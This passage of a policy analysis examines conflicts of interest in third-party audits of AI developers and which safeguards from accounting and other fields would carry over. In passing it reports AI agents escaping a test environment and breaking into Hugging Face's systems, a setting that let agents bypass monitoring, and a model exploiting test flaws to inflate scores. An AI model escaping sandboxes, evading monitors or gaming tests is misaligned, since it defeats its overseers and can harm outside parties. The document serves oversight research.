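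In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman wrote a blog post on the Forum's ties to the AI industry, and people involved in the Forum referred him to AEF-1. In December he argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) that the standard is full of loopholes. He also noted that nearly all of the standard's 39 references concern AI, although medicine and other fields have studied conflicts of interest for decades.

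Bak-Coleman first objects that the checklist asks only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He names a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and contributed to its *Frontier Risk Report*. The report covered OpenAI, but its checklist did not mention the earlier job.

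METR disclosed the job talks between one of its staff and Anthropic, even though it had correctly answered no to the checklist's question. The general duty to disclose conflicts can therefore cover ties that the specific questions miss, but only if the evaluator thinks they are worth mentioning. Evaluators with an unconscious bias are poorly placed to judge that. The checklist could easily cover the past four years, and this would exclude nobody from a field with few qualified people.

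A second gap concerns competitors. OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking AEF-1's rule on control, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which Anthropic invested in during 2025 and which is now assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic still has a stake or any control. If it does, Illinois law would stop Anthropic from hiring Goodfire as its auditor but would not stop OpenAI from doing so. A competitor's influence would probably make findings harsher, which is still sponsor bias. American heart specialists let a panel member with a link to a competing product join the discussion but not vote on recommendations that the link affects.

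To illustrate the rest, Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, takes money from a charity whose founder was asked to invest in the same developer, and hopes for another invitation. He says no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The standard covers shares held directly by a spouse or dependant, so the gap concerns shares held by other relatives and friends.

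More disclosure questions could reveal relatives' shares and donors' investments, but they would not remove the conflict of interest that comes from wanting future access. Every evaluator that hopes to return has this conflict, so disclosing it barely helps readers decide which reports to trust. A code that evaluators write for themselves cannot remove the conflict as long as developers decide whom to invite.

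### How the instruments compare

| Instrument | Who picks and pays | Ties barred | What the auditor examines | Who gets the full report | Who oversees the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Financial interest either way; fees tied to results | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Developer | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Company | None defined | Whether safety controls work | Company and its board committee | Nobody outside the company |
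| EU code of practice | Developer picks; payment left open | General independence, with few details | Systemic risks of a model | Developer; AI Office if confidentiality terms allow | Nobody directly |
| EU Commission evaluations | Commission | Dependence on any AI provider | Compliance or systemic risks | Commission | Commission |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Platform | Related services within 12 months; over 10 years' service; fees tied to results | Compliance with the platform's legal duties | Platform, Commission and national regulator | Commission can question auditors; no routine inspection |
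| AEF-1 | Left to the parties | Control by the company under review | Left to the parties | Left to the parties | Nobody |

None of these instruments defines how low a catastrophic risk must be before an auditor may call it acceptable, or sets a fixed waiting period for people who move between an auditor and a developer. A client that chooses its own auditor need not disclose how many others it approached, whether it dismissed one over a disagreement, or what an abandoned draft contained. The instruments also don't guarantee that an auditor who criticizes a developer will get access to its next model.

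## Which hiring and payment safeguards would carry over

A rule that helps keep accountants honest may do nothing for AI audits, or may do harm by excluding some of the few people able to carry them out. The case for borrowing a safeguard from another field rests on three premises:

1. The safeguard acts on a route by which bias enters audits of AI developers.
2. The conditions it depends on exist, or someone can build them.
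3. Its cost in expertise or access does not cancel the gain.

The third premise matters a great deal in such a small field. Readers learn of a flaw only if the auditor both finds and reports it. Suppose auditors find 80% of serious flaws and report 70% of those, so readers learn of 56%. A new rule raises the reporting rate to 90% but excludes the most experienced auditors, and those who remain find only 60% of serious flaws. Readers now learn of 54%. The rule would help only if the detection rate stayed above about 62%. Nobody has measured either rate for AI audits, so the verdicts in the table rest on judgement about how each safeguard would affect the two rates.

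| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | Choice of a lenient auditor; hope of being rehired | A body to assign auditors; a duty on developers to admit them | Carries over |
| Pooled funding | Fees from the client | Central assignment; contributions developers can't withdraw | Carries over, but does little alone |
| Fees independent of results | Payment for a good report | Only a contract term | Carries over, with a small effect |
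| Fee caps | Dependence on one client | More clients than the industry has | Fails at accountants' thresholds |
| Ban on consulting for the client | Other business with the client; auditors checking their own work | Auditors who can live without that business | Carries over |
| Equity ban | A stake in the client's value | A way for former employees to sell shares | Carries over for lead auditors |
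| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a job; loyalty to old colleagues | Enough experts without recent ties | Carries over for people leaving an auditor; needs exceptions for people joining one |
| Rotation | Gradual drift; hope of future work | Several capable auditors | Carries over for individuals, not yet for organisations |
| Overseer of auditors | Softened or careless reports | Inspectors, legal powers and agreed criteria | Carries over in part |

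### Who chooses the auditor and who pays

Central assignment clearly meets the first premise, since developers pick nearly all their auditors. It can also help despite the shortage of auditors, which looks like a bigger problem. A random draw like the one in Gujarat could send a cybersecurity firm to judge a biological risk, but the assigning body can limit the draw to auditors qualified in the subject. Two qualified auditors are enough, because a random draw stops the developer from choosing the more lenient one. If only one is qualified, assignment still stops the developer from dismissing that auditor.

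The main objection to having a public body assign auditors is that it may choose slowly or badly. Stein and colleagues describe public tendering as inflexible, which matters to a developer weeks from a release. A standing panel of approved auditors would save time. For the most safety-critical work, they recommend that public bodies go beyond assigning auditors and take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests of models. Private firms could do governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public oversight. Either arrangement needs a law or a binding promise, because a developer that is free to refuse an assigned auditor can keep refusing until it gets one it likes.

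Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding. In September 2026, it chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled or government source. Anthropic is paying because neither source exists yet, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

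The objection to pooled funding is that it changes little if the developer still chooses the auditor. An auditor that wants another $5 million from the pool will try to please whoever awards the next job.

Making auditors' fees independent of their results costs almost nothing, and OpenAI's contracts and Illinois law already require it. But auditors who hope for another contract still have a reason to please the client.

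### Fee caps and bans on other ties

Under the accountants' 15% limit on income from one client, a firm whose clients all pay the same amount needs at least seven clients. A specialist that audited only the six companies that signed the White House Accord would exceed the limit, because each would provide about 17% of its income if they paid equally. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors may need clients outside the leading developers.

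A cap could also favour the wrong firms. Accenture would fall well under it, because $200 million a year from Anthropic would be a small share of a global consultancy's revenue. But Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A small specialist with no other tie to Anthropic could exceed the cap.

A ban on consulting and other business would directly address Accenture's position. On the day Anthropic announced the deal, more than 100 people published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for embedded evaluators that have no "other significant commercial business" with the leading AI companies, a condition Accenture appears to fail.

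The case against such a ban is that large firms have the staff and money to expand auditing quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that professional services firms could work with specialists as subcontractors or in a consortium. Large firms with no business ties to a developer could then replace those that have them. The ban should still let auditors tell a developer about mistakes they find. METR's comments improved Anthropic's risk reports, and giving such comments is not selling a separate service.

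Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer under audit, while other team members may hold some if they disclose it. They make this exception because many experts own shares in AI companies, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell at short notice. However, a lead auditor without shares could put their name to work done by a subcontractor who has them. Brundage and colleagues think this could happen under any conflict-of-interest rule, and suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally. A stricter version would also bar shareholders from making any judgement that others on the team can't check.

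Cooling-off periods have different effects depending on whether people are moving from auditor to developer or from developer to auditor. A wait before an auditor's employee can join the developer doesn't deprive the audit of expertise. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that people with the right skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. A wait may therefore put off some recruits, but those offers are also the reason to have one.

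Making a developer's former employees wait before they can audit it has a bigger drawback for AI audits, because their knowledge of its systems goes out of date quickly. But past work for a developer does create a conflict of interest. Bak-Coleman describes a researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor on the system card for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs as subcontractors, but not lead the audit. This would keep most of their knowledge available while leaving the final judgement to someone else.

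### Rotation among very few auditors

Suppose only two organisations can review a developer's whole risk report, and a rotation rule makes them alternate every three years. Each knows it will probably return three years after it leaves, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. The incoming team also has to learn how the company works. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and several new models could appear before a replacement team understood the company as well as its predecessor did. Studies of accounting found weaker audits in a new firm's first years, even though what those firms audited changed much more slowly.

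A new organisation may also bring less fresh scepticism if it has ties to the one it replaces. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that a METR board member who was formerly METR's chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Such ties are common in a small field and don't show that either organisation is biased, but they make replacing METR with Transluce less of a change of firm than it appears.

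The second and third premises therefore do not hold for now when whole organisations must rotate. Rotating the lead reviewer within an organisation is more practical, at least if it has several dozen staff. The new lead can question old assumptions while colleagues retain what the team has learned.

Developers could also admit two organisations at once. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for several embedded evaluators with different expertise, who would be free to publish their disagreements. This gives readers a second opinion without replacing the first team, but it takes more of the developer's time and creates more opportunities for leaks. If the two teams review different subjects, as OpenAI's four assessors mostly do, neither checks the other's conclusions.

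### Refusing fees while depending on access

An auditor that takes no fees, such as METR, already complies with every fee rule but still depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

An auditor can reduce this dependence by doing other work. In a discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a Redwood Research staff member wrote that losing the organisation's official relationships with developers would be disappointing but would not threaten its existence. Such an organisation can be blunt without risking its survival. However, an auditor with no inside access would have to rely on what companies disclose, as AI Lab Watch did when it rated them.

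A fixed term of guaranteed access would help more. A developer could promise to admit an auditor to its next three major models, whatever the auditor writes about the first. The auditor would then have little to lose by criticising the first two, though it might become more cautious as the term ended. Having a public body assign auditors could prevent that too. Neither safeguard removes experts from the field, but so far developers still decide which auditors to invite back.

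Money can also reach an auditor from a developer's employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees made up 32% of its 2025 revenue, and those from OpenAI employees another 6%. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and had done no paid evaluations. If Anthropic had paid that 32% as a client, the share would have been more than twice the accountants' 15% threshold.

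Donations differ from fees because separate donors can't threaten to leave together as easily as a single client can threaten to leave. Some donors may even want stricter audits. Miles Brundage's institute AVERI promotes AI auditing and has taken donations from non-executive employees of AI developers. He told Kahn that these donors would love to see more accountability. But if a donor's wealth is mostly shares in a developer, the auditor's income may rise and fall with that company's value. Disclosure lets readers see this connection, which a cap on fees wouldn't cover.

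Money from other philanthropists has critics too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much research on AI risk. A donor worried about catastrophe might reward alarming findings. Public funding or a compulsory levy would free auditors from depending on donors' opinions, but they would then depend on whoever controls that money.

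### An overseer for auditors who still work for the client

Brundage and colleagues leave the developer as the usual client in the near term, and rely on conflict rules and an "auditor of auditors" to limit its influence. They model this overseer on the PCAOB, which inspects American accounting firms. The overseer would be a nonprofit that sets standards with a government's approval, inspects audits, and withdraws an auditor's accreditation after serious failures. They want its board to include people from outside both AI and auditing, and suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members, to make the overseer harder to capture.

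Such a body could have a second team repeat part of an audit with the same access. This would raise the chance of catching an auditor that softened its findings, and might reveal drift that the auditor hadn't noticed. But repeating one audit in ten would require roughly a tenth as many experts as the audits themselves, and the field has very few. The second team would also lack agreed criteria. It could fault an auditor for hiding a limit on its access, but would struggle to show that a risk the auditor called "low" was really moderate.

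The overseer is therefore worth building before those criteria exist, but at first it could enforce good procedure better than sound conclusions. An auditor would still want to please the developer, but would also fear the overseer. Brundage and colleagues don't regard this as a permanent answer and call for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. They list payment by insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy as possibilities, but recommend none yet because there is little evidence on how well they work.

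### The AI Assessment Fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes one version of the levy, in which leading AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund that chooses and pays the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion would then pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor.

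A developer that rents computing power has less capital spending than one that builds its own data centres, so under the formula it could pay little even if its models were just as dangerous. A levy on total spending on computing would be fairer.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set standards for assessors, rotate them and give them a protected way to report interference. The proposal meets the first premise well because it pools money and assigns assessors centrally.

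The fund's assessors would want to please it, which helps if it rewards accuracy. But Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could start the fund and supply its first money. If companies are free to stop contributing, the fund's managers have a reason to keep them content as a group, so developers could together press for gentler audits even though each would have less influence over its own auditor. A compulsory levy, set for several years at a time, would remove most of that pressure.

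Money alone would not give the assessors access. Koivula and Tlaie want sanctions against companies that retaliate, but a nonprofit can impose them only if a law or contract allows it. The fund could start as a voluntary trial, but it would need legal powers to deal with a developer that objects to its assigned assessor.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments license private regulators and require every developer to buy oversight from one. The government sets the safety outcomes, and the private regulators work out how to achieve and check them. Supporters hope competition will produce better methods than a government agency could design.

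The nonprofit Fathom promotes a similar model and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary version in which companies opt in and receive "a trusted signal" and greater legal clarity. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, one of the model's promoters compares verification to an independent crash test of the product, as opposed to an audit of whether a company kept its promises. This would avoid a weakness of Illinois law, which lets developers set their own thresholds. However, such a test requires a standard for passing, and none exists yet for catastrophic AI risk.

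*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a Connecticut pilot that may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help developers in court without giving them full immunity. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers.

Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, as securities issuers did with credit-rating agencies. A verifier would want to please the developer without being so lenient that it lost its licence. Competition would then reward leniency, which is consistent with Skreta and Veldkamp's model of ratings. The danger grows if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as it would have under the version of California's SB 813 that Weil criticises. The Center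 for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, likewise warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that poorly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

Weil also doubts that revoking licences would solve the problem. He argues that a government with enough experts to judge the verifiers has much less reason to hire them. This goes too far, since inspecting a sample of audits takes fewer people than doing them all. But he is right that a government with no technical experts couldn't tell a lenient verifier from a careful one.

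Licensing would carry over better if a central body assigned the licensed organisations to developers. The organisations could still compete, but for the approval of a public body that compared their accuracy. Developers could no longer choose who audits them, so the model would lose some of its appeal to supporters of a free market in verification.

### Auditors working for insurers

Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, and would put insurers in charge of verification. An insurer could hire its own specialists or pay an outside auditor. The auditor would want to please the insurer, which loses money on claims if it underestimates a risk, and loses the customer if it overestimates the risk and charges too much.

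Fire insurers played this role in 1894, when they backed the new Underwriters Laboratories because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy an appliance are usually those it would hurt, so they demand a safe one. AI can harm people who never chose to use it, so he expects customers to put less pressure on developers to make it safe.

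An insurer also has reason to keep checking after it sells a policy. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the insurer benefits directly from any later fall in risk, and that it can encourage precautions and monitor its customers. For common losses, such as those from ordinary cyberattacks, an insurer's incentive to keep checking is probably better than a developer's.

It is much weaker for catastrophes, because an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. Suppose a developer with $10 billion of cover has a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe, about what Weil says COVID-19 cost the United States. The insurer expects to pay $50 million for the smaller disaster and only $10 million for the larger, although the expected harm from the larger is 320 times as great. An auditor trying to please this insurer would spend most of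 its time on the smaller disaster.

Weil acknowledges that an insurer has no more at stake in such extreme cases than a paid auditor. He would require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. He also suggests making every leading developer pay a share if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. This would give developers a reason to want strict audits of their rivals. Some precautions, such as better protection against theft, would reduce both ordinary and catastrophic losses.

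Insurers may also lack the information they need. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price risk without building the means to check it. This argument mainly concerns businesses that use AI, and a law could give insurers access to developers as a condition of cover. But it still casts doubt on the idea that insurers will build good audits simply because they have money at stake.

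Insurers are not neutral about AI either. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* argues in their favour that they want both adoption and safety, because wider use of AI opens a new market for them. An insurer competing for a developer's business may therefore accept a doubtful risk, especially if its managers expect to leave before any claim arrives.

Several of the people behind these proposals have ties to one another. Weil and two people from the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' paper. According to Kahn, that company and Fathom have both given money to AVERI. These ties are a reason to test insurer-led audits before adopting them widely, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

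Insurers could reasonably choose and pay auditors when their policies fully cover the harms being audited. For catastrophic risk, the auditor needs a client that cares about losses beyond any policy limit. This suggests having a public body assign the work and pay for it from a compulsory levy. That body could still favour national prestige or fear embarrassing a company it had promoted, so it would need an outside check.

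## Which scope, method and publication safeguards would carry over

A developer can still limit what an auditor examines, how it tests or what it publishes, even when the auditor is centrally assigned and paid through a levy. The table lists nine safeguards against such limits, each assessed using the three premises already applied to hiring and payment.

| Safeguard | What it acts on | What it needs | Verdict |
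|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum scope set by an outsider | A client that leaves out the risky part | A body to write and update it | Carries over |
| Right to follow evidence | The same, once the auditor has a clue | Spare time and quick decisions on access | Carries over, within a limit on extra days |
| Published log of requests and refusals | Readers who mistake a partial audit for a full one | A right to publish | Carries over |
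| Disclosure of instructions | A narrow or slanted question | A right to publish | Carries over |
| Methods fixed in advance | Choosing an analysis after seeing the results | Someone outside to hold the plan | Carries over for planned tests |
| Blind scoring of transcripts | The allegiance effect | Transcripts that don't reveal the client | Carries over in part |
| Second team re-checking a random sample | Softened or careless findings | The same access for both teams | Carries over for facts, less well for judgements |
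| No veto over conclusions | Suppressed reports | A contract term or a law | Carries over |
| Unredacted copy for a regulator or board | Redactions that hide important evidence | A recipient with expertise and legal protection | Carries over best with a regulator |

### Deciding what to examine

In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research investigated how AI agents at OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, four more than originally planned, working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and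 colleagues, 2026), OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the investigators could address gaps in their drafts, but it could have refused.

A minimum scope would take some of these choices away from the developer. It should cover every version of a model in use, including those only staff can access. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for audits that examine a well-behaved flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company.

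An outside body can also set the scope badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) thinks New York City's hiring-audit law was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. CDT (2025) had already warned against pursuing specific questions at the expense of broader inquiry. The scope an outside body sets should therefore be a minimum that the auditor can add to.

The access an audit needs depends on the claim being tested. Goyal and colleagues trained small programs to act as auditors and varied their access to the model. In one task, a developer sometimes passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Programs with access only to the model's final predictions detected this no better than chance, however many queries they made, while those with access to its internal workings did better. In another task, measuring whether a model treated two groups differently,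 extra queries helped more than deeper access. Both experiments used very small models, so the figures may not apply to large ones, but the results are a reason to set the minimum access separately for each kind of claim.

No list can anticipate everything an audit will need to examine. When METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, it found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and let it bypass the monitoring. METR said some of the flaws it found would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems. Charnock and colleagues would give embedded evaluators any further information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. The work could then go on indefinitely, but reserving a fixed share of the audit's days for unplanned questions would limit it.

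### Telling readers what the auditor did not see

A log of requests takes little effort to keep. It should include what the auditor asked for, what the developer refused and why, and how each refusal affected the conclusions. A count of refusals alone could mislead, because a developer that grants 48 of 50 requests may have refused the two that mattered. Transluce has agreed with OpenAI to publish an account of this kind, so other auditors can reasonably ask for the same right. If an entry would reveal a secret, such as an unannounced model, the auditor can describe the request in general terms and give the details to a regulator.

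The log would also support a rule that Brundage and colleagues borrow from financial auditing, under which the auditor should draw an adverse inference if a developer refuses access without adequate justification. Readers who find the developer's reason convincing could then disagree with the auditor.

Publishing the auditor's instructions is just as easy, and English courts already require expert witnesses to disclose theirs. A reader who knows the client asked only about novices will not assume the auditor also considered trained biologists.

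Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, would attach three facts to every important record: whether the observation was complete, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor excluded and why. They cite a system that checked public web addresses but stopped reading each page at about 8 megabytes, so its record of a longer page could be authentic and tamper-proof but cover only the beginning. An auditor with a perfect copy of Anthropic's monitoring logs would have had a similar problem, since the logs would have omitted whatever the monitoring missed.

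### Fixing the method and checking the scores

An auditor who chooses an analysis after seeing the results may drift towards the one that suits the client. The choice of analysis can make a large difference, as it did for METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, in which the auditor records its questions, measures and criteria for success before testing begins. The auditor could keep its test questions secret by filing the full plan with an outside body and publishing a version that leaves them out.

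However, a plan should not stop an auditor from correcting a faulty test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4, which at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and discounting these cut the estimate to about 6 hours. The correction was justified, but a developer would usually prefer a lower figure in a safety review. Publishing both figures lets readers judge the change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* similarly tells evaluators who refine a test as they go to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

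For blind scoring, the auditor would mix transcripts from several developers' models, remove the names and give the transcripts to scorers in random order. Some scorers will still guess the developer, because a model's answers may refer to its maker or have a recognisable style. The auditor also cannot blind an interviewer or the person who writes the overall conclusion. The forensic evidence on hiding information is mixed, but blind scoring takes little extra work and applies to ambiguous material, where experts have the most room to favour a client.

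Auditors often use AI models as scorers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises checking their scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Adding more AI scorers is a poor substitute if they share a weakness. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula from reliability engineering for the chance that k such checkers all miss a flaw:

γ + (1 − γ)q^k

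Here γ is the chance that something the checkers share, such as the model they are built on, hides the flaw from all of them, and q is each checker's chance of missing the flaw if nothing shared hides it. If γ is 10% and q is 20%, one checker misses 28% of flaws and two miss about 14%, but adding more checkers never lowers the figure below 10%. Pairing one checker with an unrelated one that also misses 28% would lower it to about 8%. The 8% is optimistic, because even unrelated checkers tend to miss the same difficult cases.

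A second human team should choose its own sample and score it without seeing the first team's results. If the first team softened five of its 100 judgements and the second re-checked 20 at random, the same share as in Gujarat, the second team would have a 68% chance of re-checking at least one of the five. Like an overseer, the second team would catch softened facts more easily than softened judgements of risk. Re-reading transcripts takes far fewer people than repeating an audit, but the developer has to give a second team access.

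### Vetoes, redactions and the full report

Anthropic did not use its veto over METR's October review, so it would have lost nothing by giving the veto up in that case. Brundage and colleagues would still let a developer correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions at set points. The auditor would keep these responses on record, and an arbitrator could settle disputes. Charnock and colleagues' proposal for embedded assessments allows narrow redactions of sensitive information, but not removing a finding because it is unfavourable. The auditor would tell readers whether any redaction mattered to its conclusions.

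The developer could still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so someone else needs the full text. A board committee can put pressure on executives, but it is part of the company. A regulator is a stronger check if it employs people who can understand the report. Charnock and colleagues would involve the government only when other means had failed to resolve a serious concern, so regulators would be unable to spot problems that the board had played down.

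They also warn that courts may be able to compel disclosure of documents once a company has shared them, which gives companies a reason to withhold them. An exemption from freedom-of-information requests, like the one in Illinois, would not solve this problem on its own. Legislators could also shield audit reports from lawsuits, but that would keep evidence from people a developer had harmed.

### Assurance levels and access levels

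A developer could accept all nine safeguards and still commission a short, shallow audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence readers can place in an audit.

| Level | Time | Access | What a reader may conclude | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a little internal information | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that take skill to draw out; differences between policy and practice; deliberate concealment |
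| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the models' workings; safety documents, sample logs and staff interviews | The developer did what it said in the areas examined | Problems in other areas; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with continuous monitoring | Full access to all models and authority to examine anything | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
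| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | The conclusion holds even if the developer is trying to cheat | New methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant early investment. METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic had roughly the length and access of AAL-2, but it addressed one question rather than the company's overall risk.

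Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to come with a list of the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse or go back for review when those conditions change.

The EU code of practice promises outside evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. In their January 2026 paper on access, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which they match to three standards that the code mentions:

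- **AL1, "best practice".** Evaluators can question several versions of the model, including one without safety training, and read its written reasoning. They receive basic information about training and safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
- **AL2, "the state of the art".** Evaluators can also retrain the model on their own data and see the probabilities it gives to possible next words. They learn in detail how the developer ran its own tests.
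- **AL3, "more innovative".** Evaluators get full access to the model's internal activity, a detailed breakdown of its training data and the developer's complete test reports. They have more than 20 business days.

This is their reading of the code, not the AI Office's. Access in practice has fallen short even of AL1, since outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without much added security risk.

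### One commission under two sets of terms

Suppose a developer wants outside evidence on whether its new model could break into a company's network. The figures are invented, and the auditor is equally honest and skilled in both cases.

Under terms set by the client, the developer gives the auditor the public version of its model for five days. The auditor tests the model on 40 attack tasks. It completes 6, refuses 14 and fails 20. The auditor asks for a version without safeguards, and the developer declines. The contract forbids the auditor to mention this and requires the developer's approval of the final text.

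Under the nine safeguards, a public body sets a minimum scope that allows 20 working days and adds the version of the model that the developer's staff use, which has no safeguards of its own. Before testing, the auditor registers that completing 15 of the 40 tasks will count as a serious capability. On day 12 the auditor notices an unfamiliar setting in the documentation, asks about it, and learns that some business customers can switch off the model's safeguards.

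| Subject | Sentence under client-set terms | Sentence under the safeguards | What changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | We tested the new model. | The developer asked us about the public version. We also tested the staff version, as the minimum scope requires. | Minimum scope; disclosed instructions |
| Result | The model completed 6 of 40 tasks. | The public version completed 6 of 40 tasks and refused 14. The staff version completed 20, above the 15 we had set in advance as serious. | Minimum scope; methods fixed in advance |
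| Scoring | We reviewed every transcript. | Blind scorers rejected 2 of the staff version's 22 apparent successes. A second team re-scored 16 of the 80 transcripts and disagreed about one. | Blind scoring; second team |
| Customers | None | Some business customers can switch the safeguards off. | Right to follow evidence |
| Gaps | None | The developer refused us logs of staff use, citing privacy. We draw no conclusion about misuse by staff. | Log of refusals |
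| Conclusion | The model poses no significant risk of cyberattack. | The public version showed little ability in our tests. Without safeguards the model has a serious capability, and some customers can use it that way. | All of the above; no veto |

Both reports accurately give the public version's score as 6 out of 40, but the audit safeguards changed what readers could infer from it. The regulator also learns from the unredacted copy which attacks worked and which customers can switch off the model's safeguards, though the text of the public report stays the same. If the staff version had also scored low, the longer report would have been much better evidence of safety than the short one, so a developer with a safe model can also benefit from the audit safeguards.

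Even the longer report reaches only AAL-1, because it rests on four weeks of questioning one model. An assurance level describes the depth of an audit, not whether the client could have vetoed it.

### Leaks, secrets, refusals and invalid tests

The auditor can often keep details of a weak safeguard from criminals by putting those details in a confidential annex and delaying publication until the developer has fixed the flaw, although someone could steal any full copy of the report. If the flaw can't be fixed, even disclosing that it exists shows attackers where to look, while saying nothing misleads everyone who relies on the model. No publication rule removes that conflict, and the UK AI Security Institute lists what evaluators should share about their methods as an open question.

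Trade secrets are easier to protect when the auditor needs only a sample. Charnock and colleagues point out that training materials are sensitive mainly in bulk, so an auditor could inspect a random selection on a company laptop. Auditors will still remember what they learn, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't remove it. Secrets are hardest to protect when the audit's conclusion is itself commercially valuable, such as how fast a company's research is accelerating, because the developer must either reveal part of the secret or leave the public without an answer.

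Developers can also refuse strict terms while audits are voluntary. Suppose that, of 100 developers with a serious flaw, 80 accept an audit on terms they set, and the auditors find 40% of the flaws. Readers then learn of 32 flaws. If safeguards raise the detection rate to 80%, readers learn of more flaws only if more than 40 of those developers still accept. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may be more willing to commission occasional reviews when they expect good news, so those that drop out could be the ones that most need an audit. In *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, Shlegeris writes that making companies easy to compare gives them more reason to withhold information. Customers or insurers could insist on strict terms, but only a legal duty to accept them would fully solve this problem.

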